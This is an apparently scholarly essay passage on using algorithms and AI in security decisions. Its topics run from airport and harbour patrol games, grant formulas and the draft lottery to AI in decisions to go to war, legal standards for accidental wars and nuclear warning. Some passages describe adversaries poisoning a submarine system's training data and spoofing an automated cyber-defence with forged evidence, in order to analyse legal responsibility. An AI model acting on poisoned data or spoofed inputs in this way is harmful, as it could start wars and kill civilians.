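Los Angeles airport was the first to use a security game in daily operations. Its police had been moving a checkpoint among the roads into the airport with some random variation, but they never used the same road two days running, so an observer could always rule out the previous day's road. In August 2007 they adopted ARMOR, a program that schedules the checkpoints and the bomb-sniffing dog patrols in the eight terminals. It accounts for several kinds of attacker, such as well-financed terrorists and amateurs, and the likelihood of each. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) claims that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled". Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, and the program displays a warning if this would spoil the schedule. In practice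 they left the schedules unchanged. The developers took this as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that the officers had no independent way to judge the schedules.

The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, faced a much larger problem and began piloting a similar program, IRIS, on international flights in October 2009. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a test with 2,571 flights in a week. Each flight needed four values, for the defender and the attacker with and without a marshal aboard, so officials would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. Instead they scored general attributes of flights, which took 114 entries, and the program calculated the values from those scores. This saved a lot of work, but it meant one doubtful score could change the protection of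 hundreds of flights. The formula that combines the scores is confidential.

The Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in Boston harbour since April 2011, and later extended it to New York, Los Angeles and other ports. PROTECT assumes, as in the example, that the attacker gains what the defender loses. It also assumes that he makes mistakes, so he is more likely to choose a better target but does not always choose the best one. According to *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), a contracted company of risk analysts supplied the targets' values, based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. Nobody in the Coast Guard may be able to explain why a ferry terminal received its score.

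### What the evaluations measured

Attacks are so rare that a test alternating between old and new schedules for months would probably record none under either. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) add that switching a protection on and off would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. They call deterrence "generally unmeasurable", since nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to attempt.

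The developers therefore tested ARMOR in simulations and a laboratory experiment. In simulations using the airport's own game models, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR earned an average score of 1.11, while six teams sent to terminals with equal odds earned −1.47. ARMOR would thus do better with half as many teams, but the scores use values that the police supplied and assume that attackers behave as the model predicts. The laboratory experiment tested the second assumption. Volunteers played for real money in a game where they tried to steal treasure from pirates, and ARMOR's schedules beat equal odds in every condition. The volunteers were trying to win, but terrorists may behave differently.

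Airport checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into this increase, because the number of checkpoints changed. The police had also received a bigger security budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once, and the schedule was designed to stop attackers, not drivers carrying drugs. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a retrospective by ARMOR's developers, the police were satisfied enough to keep the system for ten years.

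The Boston evaluation is more informative about what changed. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and crews visited some valuable targets often on one day and seldom on the next. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and coverage of the valuable areas became steady. A Coast Guard team that assesses the port from al-Qaeda's perspective judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to PROTECT. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and released no details.

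*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes field evaluation as having been a major open challenge until the trial of TRUSTS, a related program for patrols on Los Angeles trains. TRUSTS targeted fare dodgers, who are common enough to count. The studies give good evidence that software makes less predictable schedules than a person does, but very little evidence about whether it prevents attacks.

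### Places with no patrol

If the ministry's list also included a fishing village valued at 2, the attacker would ignore it even if nobody ever guarded it, because he already expects to gain about 2.9 from the depot or the bridge. The best schedule therefore never sends the patrol there. This is efficient, but the villagers pay the same taxes as everyone else. They are also safe only if the attacker ranks the targets as the ministry does, and a gang that wants their boats would rank the village higher.

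In Boston, a Coast Guard user complained that PROTECT kept sending patrols to the same area. An and colleagues found that this was not an error, since the area's value was an order of magnitude greater than that of the areas crews rarely visited.

A government can guarantee every place a minimum level of protection, even if the most efficient plan would give some places less. If the patrol must spend one day in ten at the village, the ministry's expected loss rises from about 2.86 to 3.14. I think one of the best arguments for using such programs is that they can calculate how much equal treatment adds to the expected loss before anyone votes on it. They cannot determine whether protecting the villagers is worth the extra 0.28.

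### Grants and their weights

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made a guarantee of this kind, promising every state at least 0.75 per cent of the main homeland security grants. Together with smaller guarantees for territories, this took up about 40 per cent of the money, and the government divided the rest by population. For every billion dollars, Wyoming, with about half a million people, received roughly $17 per person, and California, with about 35 million, received roughly $2.30.

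Supporters of the minimum argued that terrorists could strike anywhere and that every state needed trained emergency crews. The commission that investigated the attacks replied in 2004 that the money should be distributed according to risk and vulnerability. Congress halved the minimum in 2007 and then reduced it slightly further, but did not abolish it.

Once the grants were based on risk, the argument shifted to how much weight each factor should get. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security cut New York City's grant from a separate fund for cities by 40 per cent, and its worksheet listed no national monuments or icons in the city. By 2008 population made up 40 per cent of the department's risk score and the threat of attack 20 per cent. The formula also included vulnerability, but this made no difference to who got the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits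 the government for Congress, found that the department had given every state and city the same vulnerability score.

Still, because the formula was published, New York's politicians knew what to complain about. A published formula also treats governors the same whether or not they are friendly with the president. In September 2025 the Trump administration cut awards to states that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and a federal judge blocked the cuts after the states sued. Officials who must apply a fixed formula have less room to reward or punish states in this way. Lobbyists can still try to change the formula, and small states have as many senators as large ones when Congress sets the minimum award. But a fight over a general rule is more public than many private requests, and whoever wins it has to accept the rule's results in other cases.

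### The draft lottery

During the Vietnam War, the American government used a lottery, a mechanical procedure that measures nothing, to set the order in which it drafted men. Local draft boards had been deciding which men to send, with wide discretion over who could stay at home. On 1 December 1969 officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, into a container and drew them one at a time. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, would be called first.

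The draft lottery deliberately ignored which men would make the best soldiers. Its justification was that when some men must bear a terrible burden and none has a better claim to escape it, they should face an equal risk. A program might have predicted who would serve best, and a general might have preferred its list, but choosing men more accurately would not have made the risk more equal.

The draw was meant to be random, but officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly, so dates late in the year tended to come out early. The average position was 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December ones. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which covered 14 of January's 31 dates and 26 of December's. Statisticians noticed the problem within weeks because newspapers had published the results. For the next draw, officials used random number tables to help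 shuffle the dates and numbers separately.

The draft was also unequal in a way that better shuffling could not correct, because the lottery equalised risk only among the men who entered it. Students could still defer their service, which helped families who could afford college. Somebody had to decide who was in the pool, just as somebody has to decide who may vote on a border.

Denmark still draws lots among eligible young people when too few volunteer for military service, and in 2025 it extended the draw to women.

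### Planning a whole force

The patrols, the grants and the draft all involve dividing something the state already has or has decided to raise. Deciding the size and type of forces is harder to reduce to a formula, but the Pentagon tried in the 1960s. When Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961, each service prepared its own budget, so nobody systematically compared the air force's bombers with the navy's missile submarines, although both existed to deter a Soviet attack. McNamara and his comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, grouped spending into programmes by purpose and projected the costs several years ahead. Analysts could then look for the mix of weapons that would do a given job most cheaply, which made it harder for admirals to get ships through their connections in Congress alone.

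In the best-known use of this method, McNamara's analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number would raise the figures to 39 and 77 per cent. The analysts took the small gain in industrial damage as a sign that about 400 was enough. The figures show that further warheads would destroy little more industry, but not that deterring Soviet leaders required a threat to kill tens of millions of people, or that making such a threat could be right.

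The same confidence in numbers did more damage in Vietnam, where the army used enemy dead as one measure of progress because they could be counted. Officers had reasons to inflate the counts, and even an accurate count was weak evidence of whether villagers supported the government.

The air marshals later had a milder version of this problem. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service first divided its resources between domestic and international flights by budget and staff numbers, trying to cover as many flights as possible. This step ignored risk, so the service could not be sure it was protecting the highest-risk flights. It judged its performance by a single score that merged eleven categories, which hid shortfalls in any one of them. GAO later recorded that the service had assessed risk for domestic flights, but closed another of GAO's recommendations as not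 implemented. In 2024 an inspector general reported that the service's parent agency could not tell whether sending marshals to the Mexican border had weakened air security, because it had no baseline goals for their ordinary work, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts* (2024). An optimising program told to maximise the number of flights covered would have made the neglect of risk worse.

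Newer tools can draft plans as well as compare them. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which uses language models and simulations to help commanders in Asia and Europe write and test operational plans. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project to use AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Public descriptions of both projects are more about using existing forces than choosing future ones. Planners could easily extend such tools to that choice, for example by testing a campaign with ten more submarines than the fleet has today.

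Someone would still need to choose which wars to simulate. If the president's planners run only invasions across the frontier, the results will favour tanks and aircraft. If they include floods and blockades, the results may favour engineers and patrol boats. An adviser who wanted more tanks could skew the results by writing the list of scenarios, without tampering with the program.

### Whether to have an army at all

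Costa Rica's leader José Figueres abolished the army in December 1948, a few months after winning a civil war. The 1949 constitution forbids a permanent army but allows the country to raise forces for its defence. Figueres had mixed motives, including the fear that an army might overthrow him. Costa Rica could also appeal to an inter-American defence treaty, and needed to within days, when exiles invaded from Nicaragua.

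An analyst could treat part of this choice as an optimisation problem, weighing the money saved and the lower risk of a coup against the higher risk of invasion. Economists at the University of Costa Rica have estimated that abolishing the army raised the country's long-run growth. This is useful evidence, but one country with unusual neighbours and a helpful treaty is a poor basis for advising others.

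Neutrality looks like a stronger objection to optimisation, though the patrol example suggests an answer. A neutral state promises to stay out of other countries' wars, and the promise is worth little if a program reconsiders it every year and drops it whenever an alliance would be more advantageous. But a program could compare permanent commitments instead of yearly decisions, just as the ministry in the patrol example chooses a strategy once and sticks to it because the attacker is watching. A program can therefore calculate the benefits of keeping one's word, so the difficulty with neutrality lies elsewhere.

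The choice also changes the values people use to judge it. After two generations without an army, many Costa Ricans regard its absence as part of what their country is, and would count a new army as a loss even if it cost nothing. People in a country that has defended itself with conscripts for two centuries may feel the same way about giving up their army. The program could use the values people hold now, which favour whatever the country already does, or the values they would come to hold, which depend on the option being evaluated.

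People who disagree about conscription often disagree about whether military service is a duty that citizens share or a burden the state should impose only in an emergency. A better forecast of invasion would leave much of that disagreement in place. A defender of optimisation could fairly answer that schools, like conscription, change people's values, and governments still compare the costs of schools. But most people agree on much of what a school is for.

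Switzerland has put such questions directly to its voters. In 1989, 36 per cent voted to abolish the army, far more than most politicians had expected. In 2013, 73 per cent voted to keep conscription. The votes settled what the country would do, although analysts could have told voters what each option would cost and a model might have predicted both results to within a few points.

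## The decision to go to war

A government may have only minutes to decide whether to use its army, far less than the months Swiss voters had to decide whether to keep theirs. Erskine and Miller describe two ways a machine could be involved in the decision to go to war: automated self-defence, where the machine's response may itself start a war, and decision support, where its forecasts influence a person's choice.

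Much of the detailed research on both routes comes from one project, whose recommendations appear in the Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). Its members disagree on many points, but they discussed their drafts at the same workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working independently would be.

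### From a sensor to a missile

Suppose a country's navy sends out unmanned submarines with permission to fire if the country comes under attack. One of them picks up a sound. A classifier labels its source a warship, and a second program estimates from the ship's course and speed how likely it is to attack. If the estimate passes a limit that officials set months earlier, a third program selects a response and the submarine fires. All this could take a few seconds. People made every choice that mattered before the submarine left port, without knowing which ship it would meet.

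Each step can fail. A classifier with no data on cruise ships in those waters may label one a naval vessel. The estimate of intent is even less reliable, because a ship sailing lawfully past the coast and a ship moving into firing position can follow the same course. Officials may have set the limit during a tense month and forgotten to change it when relations improved. The response may also be far larger than the threat.

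Navies already use automatic guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) distinguishes these fixed defences from learning systems that could counter-attack using a country's whole armed forces. Such a system could start a war by mistake, for example if a submarine it controlled sank a foreign warship, whereas a defensive gun that fires at a flock of birds usually does not create that risk.

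Deeks and her co-authors think states are most likely to automate self-defence against cyber attacks, which can arrive too fast for people to respond. The program would have to determine whether an intrusion amounts to an armed attack or something less serious, choose a type of reply that the law allows for that category, and keep the reply within legal limits. An enemy could exploit such a program by taking over computers in a third country's power grid and attacking through them, so that the program hits back at the grid and the third country retaliates. The enemy could also add forged videos and fake radio chatter, because the program uses such material as evidence. Armies have long tried to trick one another into fighting the wrong opponent, but a program that responds predictably makes this easier.

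Automation also interferes with the signals that states use to avoid war. Erskine and Miller point out that each side in a crisis assumes the other's decisions reflect human fear and restraint. A captain who hears a warning shot knows he is meant to turn round, but an unmanned vessel may detect only that someone has fired.

### From a report to an order

Decision support is slower and gives people more chances to catch a mistake. A satellite photographs the neighbour's fuel trucks, and a program counts them. An analyst compares the count with intercepted messages, and a second program uses both to estimate a probability. Staff officers write a summary, a general presents options and the president chooses. The main danger is that doubts are left out along the way, so the president sees the figure of 87 per cent but not the analyst's note about blurred photographs. In the case of the Chinese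 ship, a chatbot's guess became more believable once it was formatted as an ordinary intelligence report.

The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to build their own systems and give leaders conflicting advice. Agreement could mislead a leader just as badly. A single alarm from the classifier described earlier is genuine less than 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose three agencies run three such programs and all of them raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the true-alarm rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about

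47.5³ / 999 ≈ 107 to 1,

which means an attack is about 99 per cent likely. But if all three programs rely on the same satellite picture and always err together, the chance is still under 5 per cent. Human analysts make this mistake too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, who later admitted that he had lied.

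Two reported successes suggest what prediction software can do. Between 2019 and 2021, American intelligence officers and Silicon Valley contractors in Afghanistan built Raven Sentry, which used weather data, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images to predict insurgent attacks, reportedly with 70 per cent accuracy. Rhombus Power, an American company, says its software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and later estimated the date almost to the day. The Afghan result is better evidence of how well the method works, because insurgents attacked often enough for the officers to check many predictions. The Ukrainian result is a single success, described afterwards by the company that sells the software, and there is no indication of how many invasions the software predicted that never happened.

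### Six tests for a just war

Even with a perfect forecast, the president would have to decide whether a war was justified. Just war theory includes at least six tests for this, and some depend more on prediction than others.

Programs can help establish the facts behind a just cause for war, for example by detecting an invasion force. Suppose hackers working for a neighbouring state shut down a country's power grid for a week and 40 hospital patients die. A program might trace the hackers and estimate how many people died, but whether those deaths justify a war is a judgement. Past cases would show only what other governments chose to do.

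Judging whether a war has proper authority requires no forecasting. A program can check that parliament has voted and that the order came from the president, but its accuracy does not give it the right to order a war itself.

The test of right intention concerns a leader's reasons for fighting. A program has no election to win, which its defenders might count as an advantage, but a president with falling poll numbers could keep changing its assumptions until it recommended war, then cite the recommendation. If each set of assumptions has a 5 per cent chance of producing a mistaken recommendation for war, and the errors are independent, twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Although a program cannot supply the right intention, a log of every run would show these repeated attempts and so provide good evidence about the leader's intentions.

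War must also be a last resort. Suppose that fighting now would kill 10,000 people. A month of talks has a 30 per cent chance of settling the dispute, but if the talks fail, the neighbour will be better prepared and the war will kill 12,000. Talking first leads to 0.7 × 12,000, or 8,400, deaths on average, so a program that minimises deaths recommends talks. If the talks have only a 10 per cent chance, the average rises to 10,800 and the program recommends war. Even with an accurate prediction of the talks' chances, someone must judge whether a leader has to try talks that will probably fail before she starts killing people, and many would say she does. The program also compares only the options on its list, while a good negotiator may think of a new one, such as an offer to share a river.

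Proportionality requires that the harm of a war not outweigh the good it achieves. Programs could forecast deaths, refugees and wrecked hospitals, but people would have to decide how much each matters, just as they must decide how to weigh soldiers' and civilians' lives. International law has a different rule with the same name, which limits a state to the force it needs to stop an attack. Deeks and colleagues compare this legal calculation to the estimates of civilian deaths that armies already make before air strikes. They consider the legal calculation harder because it covers the overall harm to the other state, but they think solving it may only be a matter of time. They may be right about forecasting harm, but lawyers would still disagree about how much harm a given defensive aim can justify.

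Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, explains why it is difficult to apply even the test that looks best suited to a machine, prospect of success. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Rankings of military power are based on troops, equipment, money and geography, and leave out morale, will and luck. A better model might include some of these, but it would still need a definition of success. A model might give Ukraine a 15 per cent chance of recovering Crimea, a 40 per cent chance of recovering everything Russia had taken since 2022 and a 90 per cent chance of surviving as an independent state. All three figures could be correct, and Ukrainians would have to decide which outcome counted as success. Some people also fight justly with no hope of winning, as the Jews of the Warsaw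 ghetto did in 1943.

Renic applies similar doubts to limited force, such as a single missile strike, where the important forecast is whether the fighting will spread. That depends on how the other side will interpret the strike, which the other side may not yet know itself.

### Renic and Vold on wisdom in the war room

Renic is more worried about how forecasts affect the people who use them. He accepts that human leaders have a dismal record because they overestimate their chances, underestimate the costs and fight out of revenge or fear, and that a program without these motives might help. But he thinks leaders need what he calls a tragic sensibility, an acceptance that foresight is limited and that force cannot right every injustice. In his view, a system meant to optimise war encourages them to see it as an engineering problem.

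His best example is NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. Any competent program would have correctly predicted a quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The country then broke apart, and slave markets later appeared. NATO's governments needed to ask what kind of peace would follow, but a high probability of victory would have given them less reason to ask.

Renic also fears action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. He cites a journalist's report that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. They were choosing targets in a war that had already begun, so the comparison with a cabinet deciding whether to go to war is loose. Renic recommends deliberately leaving slack in the process so that leaders have time to think, even though this makes the process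 less efficient.

The philosopher Karina Vold, on the other side, argues that software should sharpen commanders' intuition instead of replacing it. She cites a researcher who interviewed thirty current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that commanders rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition when they plan. An American army handbook says that a commander may tell the staff to develop only one plan when time is very short. A program could compare many plans against the terrain, the weather, the forces on each side and the danger to civilians, and rank them for the commander. It could also draw diagrams to help her picture the situation, or use a wristband to warn her that she is too tired to think clearly. The American president's advisers, for example, were short of sleep when they met on 12 September 2001.

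Vold cautions that these benefits might not outweigh the risks. Her argument works best for the questions a president puts to a general, such as whether the air force can reach the neighbour's airfields and how many aircraft it would lose. It works less well for the decision to fight. Psychologists have found that people develop reliable intuition through long practice with clear feedback. Presidents start very few wars, so they have little trained intuition for a program to sharpen. This also weakens any argument for trusting their wisdom over the program.

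A ranked list can also do the harm Renic describes. If the program discards "telephone the neighbour's leader" because it destroys no aircraft, the president may never see that option. But Renic relies on history and argument, and does not compare leaders who had such systems with leaders who did not. A government could take both writers seriously by having the president write down her aims and the peace terms she would accept before she sees any score.

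### Whether a probability can make an attack imminent

Some of the questions in just war theory also arise in international law, where the answers are narrower. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states that use it to report to the Security Council at once. Force used in self-defence must also be proportionate and necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would work.

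Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and allow no force before an attack occurs. Others allow force against an imminent attack, using a test from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A looser view allows a state to act in the last feasible window before an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

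The 87 per cent chance of attack does not satisfy Webster's formula, because the president still has a choice of means. She can get her aircraft into the air or telephone the neighbour's leader. If getting the aircraft into the air would save most of them, a first strike might be unnecessary even if an attack were certain. A better forecast cannot change this, because necessity depends on the alternatives as well as on the chance of attack.

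Imminence is different from probability. An attack can be 87 per cent likely within ten years without being imminent, and one that could come within five minutes may be only 10 per cent likely. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts of how the law applies to cyber operations, requires a state to judge reasonably that an attack has occurred or is about to occur before acting in self-defence. Other states should assess that judgement on the information available at the time. On this approach, a score from a well-tested program could be part of the evidence, but the UN Charter sets no percentage threshold for self-defence.

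Suppose a neighbour has an estimated 87% chance of attacking because 87 of 100 past military build-ups like its own ended in an attack. This figure describes states that resembled the neighbour, and the neighbour may be bluffing, as the other 13 were. An intercepted order to attack at dawn is evidence about the neighbour itself. Such evidence is also uncertain, since spies can misread orders, but a state that bombs another should be able to point to something the other state did or decided, and a general pattern cannot provide that.

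Deeks and colleagues doubt that anyone could build the list of 100 cases. The world has recognised few incidents as armed attacks since 1945, and those few differ greatly. States also move troops to frighten a rival, as Iraq did near the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s, and a program may be unable to tell a bluff from preparation for an attack. The law is also hard to write into code. A cautious state and an aggressive one would train their programs on different examples of lawful self-defence, and each program would confirm its own government's reading of the Charter.

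### Delegating the power to start a war

A strike that international law allows may still break the attacking country's own constitution. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, treats automated self-defence as a form of delegation. A president who lets a program decide when to fire is giving a machine power similar to what American presidents have often delegated to people. In UVA Law's interview *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks recalls that Dwight Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and that more recent presidents have let the military conduct offensive cyber operations without asking them first.

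The legality of delegating the decision to go to war is unclear even when the delegate is human. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, and the two branches have argued for generations about the boundary between these powers. Deeks asks whether the president's delegations are constitutional, whether Congress may limit them and whether it can at least require the president to report them, since many are secret. She warns that delegation can weaken civilian control of the armed forces, produce actions the president did not intend and hide who really made a decision.

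Each of these problems is worse with a machine. An officer can ask what the president meant by an unclear instruction, refuse a plainly illegal order, and face a court martial for going too far. A program has only the limits that its designers wrote or trained into it. However, those limits can be more precise than an officer's orders, and Congress could read them if the president allowed it.

Other constitutions divide the power differently. The German government generally needs parliament's consent before it sends armed forces into action, although it may act first in an emergency. A country with such a rule would have to decide whether parliament could consent in advance to a fight that a machine might start years later, against an enemy not yet named. Deeks urges Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight rather than leave the matter to presidents.

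### Three accidental wars

If a state's machine starts a war by mistake, whether the state has broken international law depends on the standard of care, meaning how hard a state must try to avoid a mistake. Deeks tested the question on three imagined accidents, each involving armed unmanned submarines.

Under strict liability, a state that attacks when no attack was under way or imminent has broken the law, however careful it was. Under a standard of reasonableness, a state does not break the law if it makes an honest mistake that a careful state could have made. State practice gives some support to the reasonableness standard. In 1988 an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and killed all 290 people aboard. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other states, including Britain, France and Brazil,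 seemed to agree.

Deeks tentatively favours a reasonableness standard but would make it stricter for machines. She argues that before using a system, a state should have very high confidence in its performance, hire people to try to hack it and test it against a rival system. If governments think reasonableness doesn't require this much, she would have them adopt an "abundance of caution" standard with the same checks.

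In her first example, a flawed system leads a state's submarines to mistake two foreign warships' lawful passage through its coastal waters for an imminent attack and sink them. The state might escape responsibility if it could prove that it had trained the system on enough good data and tested it realistically. Under the stricter standard it would probably fail, since the extra checks should have revealed the flaw.

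Those checks would have to include about 30,000 realistic encounters without a single mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a submarine wrongly fires in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If the fleet then met 20,000 ships a year, a system that erred once in 10,000 encounters would wrongly attack an average of two ships a year.

In the second accident, an enemy poisons the system by secretly corrupting its training data. The submarines then mistake another country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel, and fire at the ship and a naval centre on that country's coast. If the poisoning came before the final tests, a reasonable state would probably have discovered it. If the enemy hacked the system later, despite good security, the state could plead *force majeure*, the legal excuse for events beyond a state's control. Others would argue that anyone who deploys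 such machines should expect hackers. The enemy's responsibility for the attack depends on whether it could have foreseen that the submarines would fire. The injured country might be tempted to retaliate, so Deeks says the submarines' owner should contact it immediately and might have to share technical evidence of the poisoning.

The third accident involves two competing systems that work as their designers intended. One state's submarines use sonar to examine another state's submarines, which jam the sonar. The first state's submarines treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second state's submarines respond to the gunfire by sinking them. Neither state could have found this problem by testing only its own submarines. Deeks thinks that in 2015 both states might have been able to plead *force majeure*, because such meetings were so rare. Because many navies now use unmanned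 vessels, she concludes that both states acted unreasonably by failing to foresee the escalation.

Other lawyers reject the search for reasonableness. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* reports that most commentators think a state breaks the Charter's prohibition only if it intends to use force, but argues from state practice that intention is irrelevant and the test is whether the state caused the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI reinforces a shift from intentions to effects, because an opaque system makes a state's mental state difficult or impossible to establish.

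Strict liability is simpler for victims, who would not have to investigate another country's secret testing programme. The advantage of a reasonableness standard is that an injured country has less reason to fight back if it believes an attack was an honest mistake and not an act of aggression. Deeks notes that a state might owe compensation even for a reasonable mistake, which would give victims some of the benefit of strict liability without treating every accident as a crime.

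### Who answers for a wrongful war

When a state pays compensation, its taxpayers bear the cost, and the people who chose the AI system may lose nothing. The International Criminal Court can try leaders for the crime of aggression, but its jurisdiction has many gaps, and prosecutors would struggle to convict a president who honestly believed a false warning. The AI system cannot be held responsible either, but Erskine and Miller warn that people who think of AI as increasingly human may believe it can, which would let leaders escape responsibility.

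The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, summarises his view that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime, so an autonomous weapon's mistake leaves no new accountability gap unless it leaves a larger one than the soldier's does. Heller was writing about battlefield targets. His argument is harder to apply to the decision to go to war, because a president who relied on an AI system's opaque score may be unable to answer parliament's questions about it.

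*The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) starts from the principle that nobody should be able to use lethal violence unless someone can be blamed if it is wrong, and proposes "proxy responsibility" for cases where there would otherwise be no one to blame. A government might apply such an idea by naming the minister who will answer for what a warning system does before it installs the system. The minister would then have a strong reason to insist on good tests, but could also become a scapegoat, especially if the president chose the system and the minister merely signed for it.

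Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, argues that democracies usually hold leaders to account for a war by reading the minutes, memos and legal advice that officials wrote beforehand. If a program does part of the officials' work, some of those documents will not exist, and a record of the program's calculations may explain very little. Logan thinks investigators could still apportion blame. According to a seminar notice from the Australian National University (2026), her model is the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which used new forms of evidence to settle uncertain questions without absolute certainty or ordinary bureaucratic records. In the trials over the Srebrenica massacre, prosecutors used intercepted radio conversations, aerial photographs of disturbed earth and forensic evidence from mass graves.

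Investigators of the president's war could work in a similar way. They might find that engineers had warned the ministry about false alarms, that an official lowered the alert threshold a week before the strike, and that the president ignored two other sources that contradicted the program. These findings could show who had been careless and who had wanted a war, though they would not explain how the program arrived at 87 per cent. Getting the evidence would be difficult. The Yugoslav tribunal had the Security Council's backing, but a powerful state that started a war by mistake could refuse to hand over its files.

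Osoba, who also contributed to the Australian project, would create better evidence in advance by setting minimal standards for governing AI in the organisations that decide on war. He adapts the standards from practice in private companies and argues that they can build a culture of accountability. He adds that officials need to develop judgement as well as technical knowledge, because the standards use contested ideas. In the president's ministry, the standards might require a named owner for each system, a record of every change to it and a test before each new use. Companies keep such records partly because regulators and courts can demand them. A defence ministry can often classify its records, so the same rules would achieve less unless a parliamentary committee or an inspector could read those records.

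### Whether a state can still learn from a bad war

One reason to investigate a wrongful war is to punish a leader, but Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis are more concerned with whether the state can change afterwards. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the invasion of Iraq. In 2016, seven years after the government announced it, the inquiry concluded that Britain had gone to war before exhausting peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then revised how ministers received advice and how departments challenged one another. Erskine and Davis call this institutional learning. They think international norms against war depend on it, because other countries' condemnation of an invasion can change a state's behaviour only if that state can examine what it did and reform itself.

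They expect reliance on AI to weaken this ability in four ways. New software reroutes information, so the old review procedures may no longer suit it. Opaque programs make it hard to tell which part of a decision went wrong. Ministers may build their trust in machines into their procedures, for example by cutting the time allowed for checking a forecast until nobody checks. Programs trained on past cases tend to recommend what states have done before, which makes new ideas harder to notice. Over time the state would respond less to outside criticism, even if its ministers still believed in the rules against aggression.

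Erskine and Davis present this prediction as a provocation for others to test, and no case supports it yet. Some of the things they see as obstacles to learning could also help it. Engineers can make a correction to a program permanent, whereas officials who learn a lesson retire or forget it. An inquiry could also rerun the program if someone had kept a copy of the version used on the night of the strike. If the contractor has since updated the program without saving that version, investigators could question everyone who was in the room and still not learn why the screen showed 87 per cent.

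## Nuclear launch and the agreements on human control

A large nuclear exchange might leave no parliament to investigate a wrongful war and no ministry to hand over its files. Nuclear-armed governments have therefore tried to stop a mistaken order before anyone carries it out. They use duplicate sensors, officers who check the computers and, more recently, promises that people will stay in control.

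### From a rocket's flame to a launch order

A missile fired from a silo in Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under fifteen minutes. American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England would detect the missiles later, once they had risen above the horizon. The military wants both kinds of evidence because satellites that sense heat and radars that use radio waves are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

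Officers at the warning centre in Colorado then have a few minutes to state how confident they are that the attack is real. If they are confident enough, senior commanders brief the president by telephone, and a military aide opens a briefcase containing prepared options. The president, who may have less than ten minutes to decide, picks one and proves his identity with a code. Nobody has the legal power to veto his decision. The Pentagon's command centre sends a short coded order, which the crews in silos and submarines check against their own codes. At least two officers have to act together to launch a missile, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

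Most of the automation is at the two ends of this chain, where software detects the flash, calculates where the missile is heading and carries the eventual order to the crews. People judge the warning, choose the response and turn the keys. Agahi describes several ways AI could do more of the judging. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is probably a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect broken sensors from their odd readings.

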